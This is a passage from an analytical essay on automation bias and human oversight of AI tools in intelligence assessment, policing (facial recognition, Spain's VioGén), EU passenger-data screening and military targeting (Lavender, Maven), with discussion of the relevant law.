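Nobody in this chain was obviously careless. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls the process qualification attrition, meaning the loss or weakening of assumptions, uncertainties and dissent that affect whether a decision is justified. It produces what he calls a formation–authorisation gap, in which the person who authorises a decision can no longer see, understand or challenge all the grounds on which it should rest. Hill writes about executives and offers no data, but his theory fits intelligence well because ministers almost never see the raw material.

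He distinguishes this process from shortening, because a fifty-page report can bury an important caveat that a one-page note might keep. He accepts that organisations lost caveats before AI, but thinks AI may make the problem worse by adding more intermediate summaries, each of which looks complete. For example, if a language model had condensed the analyst's paper, the official might have condensed the model's summary without opening the original.

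Each reader in the example had good reason to trust the one before. As Hardwig describes, the minister has no evidence about the accounts but has good reason to think that the analyst does. She can decide how sure she must be before she expels diplomats, but she applies that standard to the wrong probability, and she can't ask about a limitation nobody has told her about. The analyst could have asked about it only if she had received more than a rating. Hughes and colleagues want analysts to have the underlying error rates and to know where the training data came from, and they hold the analyst responsible for taking a model's limits into account.

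### What senior officials made of AI

Hughes and colleagues gathered their evidence between June 2023 and January 2024. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including analysts and assessment staff. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented outputs from a plausible classifier to respond to a fictional election threat.

The officials examined the software's outputs much more closely than they would usually examine other intelligence, and did not defer to them. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They were willing to open an investigation because of an AI output, but not to take serious action based on that output alone.

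This counts against the fear that ministers and their advisers will believe whatever a computer tells them. But the officials knew researchers were watching, the threat was imaginary, and AI was still new to most of them. Their caution also didn't always help them judge. One participant said they knew too little about AI to make a decision. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. Officials who distrust a system they don't understand will probably rely on colleagues who say they understand it.

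The officials were more willing to trust AI when other sources that people could interpret supported it. That is sensible, but it means the most important caveat to preserve is whether those sources are independent. In the election example, the human source would have reassured them even though he added no independent evidence.

Hughes and colleagues make six recommendations. They want standard terms for describing the limits of AI, and a formal programme to accredit the systems that analysts use. They recommend an assessment of analysts' training needs, basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, and optional expert briefings just before important meetings. They also propose presenting technical information in layers, so that anyone can understand the main text and those who want more detail can request it.

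The layers would mostly help people who already know what to ask. A minister with no technical background wouldn't request an annex about platforms, because she wouldn't know that the platform mattered. One participant said a report has gone wrong if it requires any skill or interpretation from its reader. If that is right, the analyst should put any caveat that could reverse the conclusion in the main text. Readers need no knowledge of AI to understand a sentence such as "we would think this unlikely if the human source had heard about the accounts from us".

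Hughes and colleagues also expect that officials may need less assurance as they get used to AI, and that the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity is a poor reason to drop the briefings, because officials could become more comfortable with a model while it was becoming less reliable. The same study cites research in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as the world came to differ from their training data.

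None of this means that analysts should do without AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use it could breach the professional standard that an assessment be comprehensive, because no team of people can read all the material the agencies now hold. Even without AI, an analyst who has time to read only a thousandth of the relevant messages doesn't judge the whole for herself. A good search tool may choose that thousandth better than chance or habit would.

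### Whether analysts can check and object

How much an analyst loses by relying on software depends on whether she can check its results. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a neural network that searched satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It was as accurate as human analysts, at 90 per cent, and eighty times faster. An analyst trained to recognise missile sites can look at each image the network picks out and see whether it is right, though she can't easily find the sites it missed.

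EMBERS, a program that used news, social media and other public data to forecast events such as riots and elections in Latin America, was much harder to check. Part of it scored the emotional tone of texts using a list of English words that American college students had rated in the 1990s. "Graduate" and "diploma" got some of the highest scores. An analyst who saw its measure of public anger rise in Caracas would have had no reason to suspect that the measure was based on American students' ratings, and she would not have found this out by reading more news from Caracas.

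Blanchard and Taddeo recommend that agencies use interpretable models where they can, arguing that these are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are well structured. They also recommend regular ethical audits against principles that each agency states in advance. One principle they suggest is protecting human autonomy by training analysts properly and giving them the opportunity to question a system's output and consider alternatives. These measures correspond closely to the two conditions of understanding a tool's limits and being free to disagree. Blanchard and Taddeo otherwise leave automation bias and analysts' cognitive autonomy to future research, so their review contains little about whether analysts question the output they are given.

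They acknowledge that checking a system may use up the time it was supposed to save, but say agencies can give much of this work to outside auditors. Auditors could have discovered where the EMBERS word list came from, but they couldn't have told the analyst in the election example that her source was repeating a rumour, because that flaw was specific to her case.

Secrecy may also make it harder to object to algorithmic advice. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, is mainly concerned with the autonomy of the people agencies watch, but part of his argument applies to analysts. He describes several problems that make one another worse: opaque software is hard for people inside an agency to question, secrecy prevents outsiders from questioning it, secretive organisations treat internal criticism as betrayal, and people accept biased results more readily because a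 machine has calculated them.

The claim about outsiders is convincing. A person whom an agency wrongly labels a threat can't point out the mistake, and an outside expert can't publish a study of a model they haven't seen. The claim about insiders has weaker support. Bellaby draws on general research about how closed groups justify harm, not on observations of analysts using AI. Hughes and colleagues report that the British assessment community trains its analysts to challenge information. This training doesn't prove that challenges are welcome shortly before a deadline, but it does mean that secretive organisations need not be conformist.

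Blanchard and Taddeo mention an American federal agency that tried using AI to generate leads. Its investigators rarely followed them because they were short of time and already had leads of their own. They were free to disagree with the system, but they rejected its leads without assessing them.

### An experiment with aircraft

Researchers can rarely observe real analysts, so they test other people on similar tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.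 Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, whatever those answers are. If people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

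How often participants gave way to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a basic briefing on AI could make an official more likely to defer to it. The estimate for the top of the index is the least certain, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum.

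Switching to match the advice does not necessarily show bias. During practice, with no time limit, participants had classified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Participants who were guessing had good reason to follow an adviser said to have passed extensive tests, and they could not know that the experimenters had made the advice correct only half the time.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues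 conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately, and suggest that their training may be the reason.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets had less reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues also surveyed the cadets in 2025 but used civilians' answers from 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is more interesting. A sensible user should pay attention to whether anyone has tested a tool, but the description was worthless in this experiment because advisers described as tested were as likely to be wrong as those described as untested. The cadets depended on what the experimenters told them about the adviser, much as a minister depends on a confidence rating.

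### Police and border alerts

#### A facial recognition match

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. According to press reports, facial recognition software had matched her to a woman in surveillance footage. A Fargo detective looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media photos and concluded that she appeared to be the suspect. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the case against her ended on 24 December.

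The human check of the match added very little evidence that it was correct. Facial recognition software searches a collection of photos for the people who look most like the suspect, so even its wrong matches tend to resemble the suspect. Suppose half of all matches are correct, and a detective who compares the photos accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Her agreement raises the chance that a match is correct only from 50 to 54 per cent. If the police had found the wrong suspects without using their faces, she might accept only 1 per cent of them, and her agreement would raise the chance to 99 per cent.

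Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone discouraged the detective from rejecting the match. The first condition failed, because someone who understood the software would have looked for a different kind of evidence. The bank records were accessible evidence in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, since an investigator could have obtained them with proper effort. The error then reached the marshals, much as an intelligence assessment reaches its readers after a caveat has been lost. The marshals had to find the person named in a warrant, and it wasn't their job to compare the photos again.

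Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match plus a photo line-up that follows directly from it. The rule comes from a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom the city's police had wrongly arrested. A witness viewing such a line-up has the same difficulty as the detective in telling the software's lookalike from the actual offender.

#### Spain's VioGén scores

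Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer answers a standard set of questions about the case, and the software rates the risk on a scale that runs up to "extreme". The rating determines how much protection the police provide. The officer can raise the rating but can't lower it.

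Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in 95 per cent of cases. They may still have used their own judgement. An officer who considers a rating too high must keep it, so the 95 per cent probably includes some cases where the officer disagreed but had no way to record it. In others, the officer may have looked carefully and found nothing to add.

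The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had a rating of low or negligible risk. The newspaper also reported that 83 per cent of active cases had such a rating. If that share was similar when these women died, a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a low or negligible rating, so the ratings do provide information about risk.

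An officer can sometimes notice what the ratings miss, because she hears how a woman answers the questions and the software receives only the answers. For example, a woman may look at the door before saying that her husband has never threatened to kill her, and the form has no place to record that look. VioGén lets the officer raise the rating in response. But if the officer is busy and the screen already shows "low", she has to take the initiative to change it, and she will seldom learn whether the woman she worried about was in danger.

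Some officers don't take domestic violence seriously, and the ban on lowering ratings prevents them from dismissing a woman whom the software rates as at risk. The ban also limits the autonomy of careful officers, but this seems justified because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a missed attack.

#### Matches in passenger data

Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a national unit in each country. Software compares the records with police databases and with preset criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Belgian Ligue des droits humains challenged the scheme, and in June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

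A member of the unit must review every match individually before passing it on. The court wanted states to give these reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking that a match is sound and doesn't discriminate. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the matching criteria without human intervention. It pointed out that an opaque system might prevent people from finding out why it produced a particular match, which could deprive passengers of an effective remedy.

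The ruling addresses both conditions for autonomy by requiring that the reviewer be able to find out why the software picked someone and that her view prevail. The court cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the people the software had matched, so they evidently need the power to overrule it.

Such frequent rejection is only partly reassuring. Many false matches probably involve two people with similar names, whom a reviewer can tell apart by date of birth. A match with the preset criteria is much harder to review. If the criteria link smuggling to cash payments and strange routes, the reviewer can confirm that a passenger paid in cash and booked such a route without learning whether he is a smuggler. The ruling also doesn't guarantee reviewers enough time, or protect them if they clear someone who turns out to be dangerous.

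### Lavender and military targeting

Much of the argument about AI in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. After the army checked a sample and found about 90 per cent of it correct, officers could approve targets without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

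The Israeli army denied this, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the software is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports about officers having only seconds were probably wrong. They argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. They make this point in a footnote that relies on other press reporting from 2024. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

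If the officers' account is right, the check they describe could catch very few errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, of whom 20 are women. An officer who confirms only that each target is male would remove those 20, leaving 80 mistakes among 980 targets, or about 8 per cent.

Many writers treat Lavender as a case of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, because officers could not reasonably check Lavender's output in 20 seconds. They see the problem as the army's misuse of the system rather than its officers' psychology.

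Training officers to resist automation bias would achieve little if they had no time to use the training, and the army decides how much time they get. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while 100 officers spending half an hour on each would need about 23. An army that chooses the first approach has decided how much checking is enough when a life is at stake, and the officer at the screen carries out that decision.

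If the rival account from Kahn and colleagues is right, the errors came from commanders who accepted a certain level of confidence, and the analysts worked within it. In both accounts, someone senior decided in advance how many mistakes were tolerable. The accounts differ over how much an individual analyst could still do about a particular mistake.

The officer could still influence other parts of the decision. The officers also told +972 Magazine that early in the war the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. The army disputes this. Such a strike would have been unjustified even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate. As with the French police officers in van den Hoven's example, a false entry can excuse an officer for believing that a man is a militant, but not for such an attack.

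Other armies are also speeding up targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that an army corps using Maven, an American system, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. In the war with Iran in 2026, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Not all of the 2,000 were there to check targets, but some would have noticed mistakes while doing other work. Each soldier in a team of 20 has more to approve and fewer colleagues who might step in to stop a mistake.

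Military crews who distrust their equipment can also kill innocent people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the system's automated identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. Being able to override a system is therefore of little use to a crew that can't tell a faulty output from a sound one, and a crew that has seconds to decide must have learned to do this beforehand.

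### Which rules apply

As of October 2026, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company uses them. The Act therefore doesn't entitle an intelligence analyst in Paris or Madrid to a system whose limits she can understand, or require her agency to give her the authority to disregard its output. The Act does apply when police use the same software to investigate ordinary crime.

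Police forces and border agencies will have to follow the Act's human oversight rules from December 2027, when the postponed duties begin. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. For remote facial recognition, Article 14 will generally require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although legislators can exempt the police. This rule would not necessarily have helped Lipps, because two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake. The passenger-data ruling already binds EU states, even when they are looking for terrorists.

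The European Convention on Human Rights also covers intelligence agencies. In 2021 its court held in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that bulk interception of communications needs independent authorisation at the start, as well as supervision and later review. These safeguards mainly protect the people under surveillance. They partly address Bellaby's worry by giving an outside body access to secret systems, but they don't cover how an agency should protect an analyst's judgement.

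International statements on military AI address automation bias more directly. An American-led political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It isn't legally binding. A broader provisional text from a UN group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. Neither passage mentions how much time an officer needs to check an output.

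The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is legitimate, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The verification rule, which predates AI, is part of a 1977 treaty that Israel hasn't joined, but the Red Cross and many states regard it as binding on everyone. It applies to the commander who organises the checking as well as to the officer who approves a name. Twenty seconds of checking may be all that is feasible when a missile is approaching a ship, but it is much harder to defend for a list of people whom an army has been tracking to their homes.
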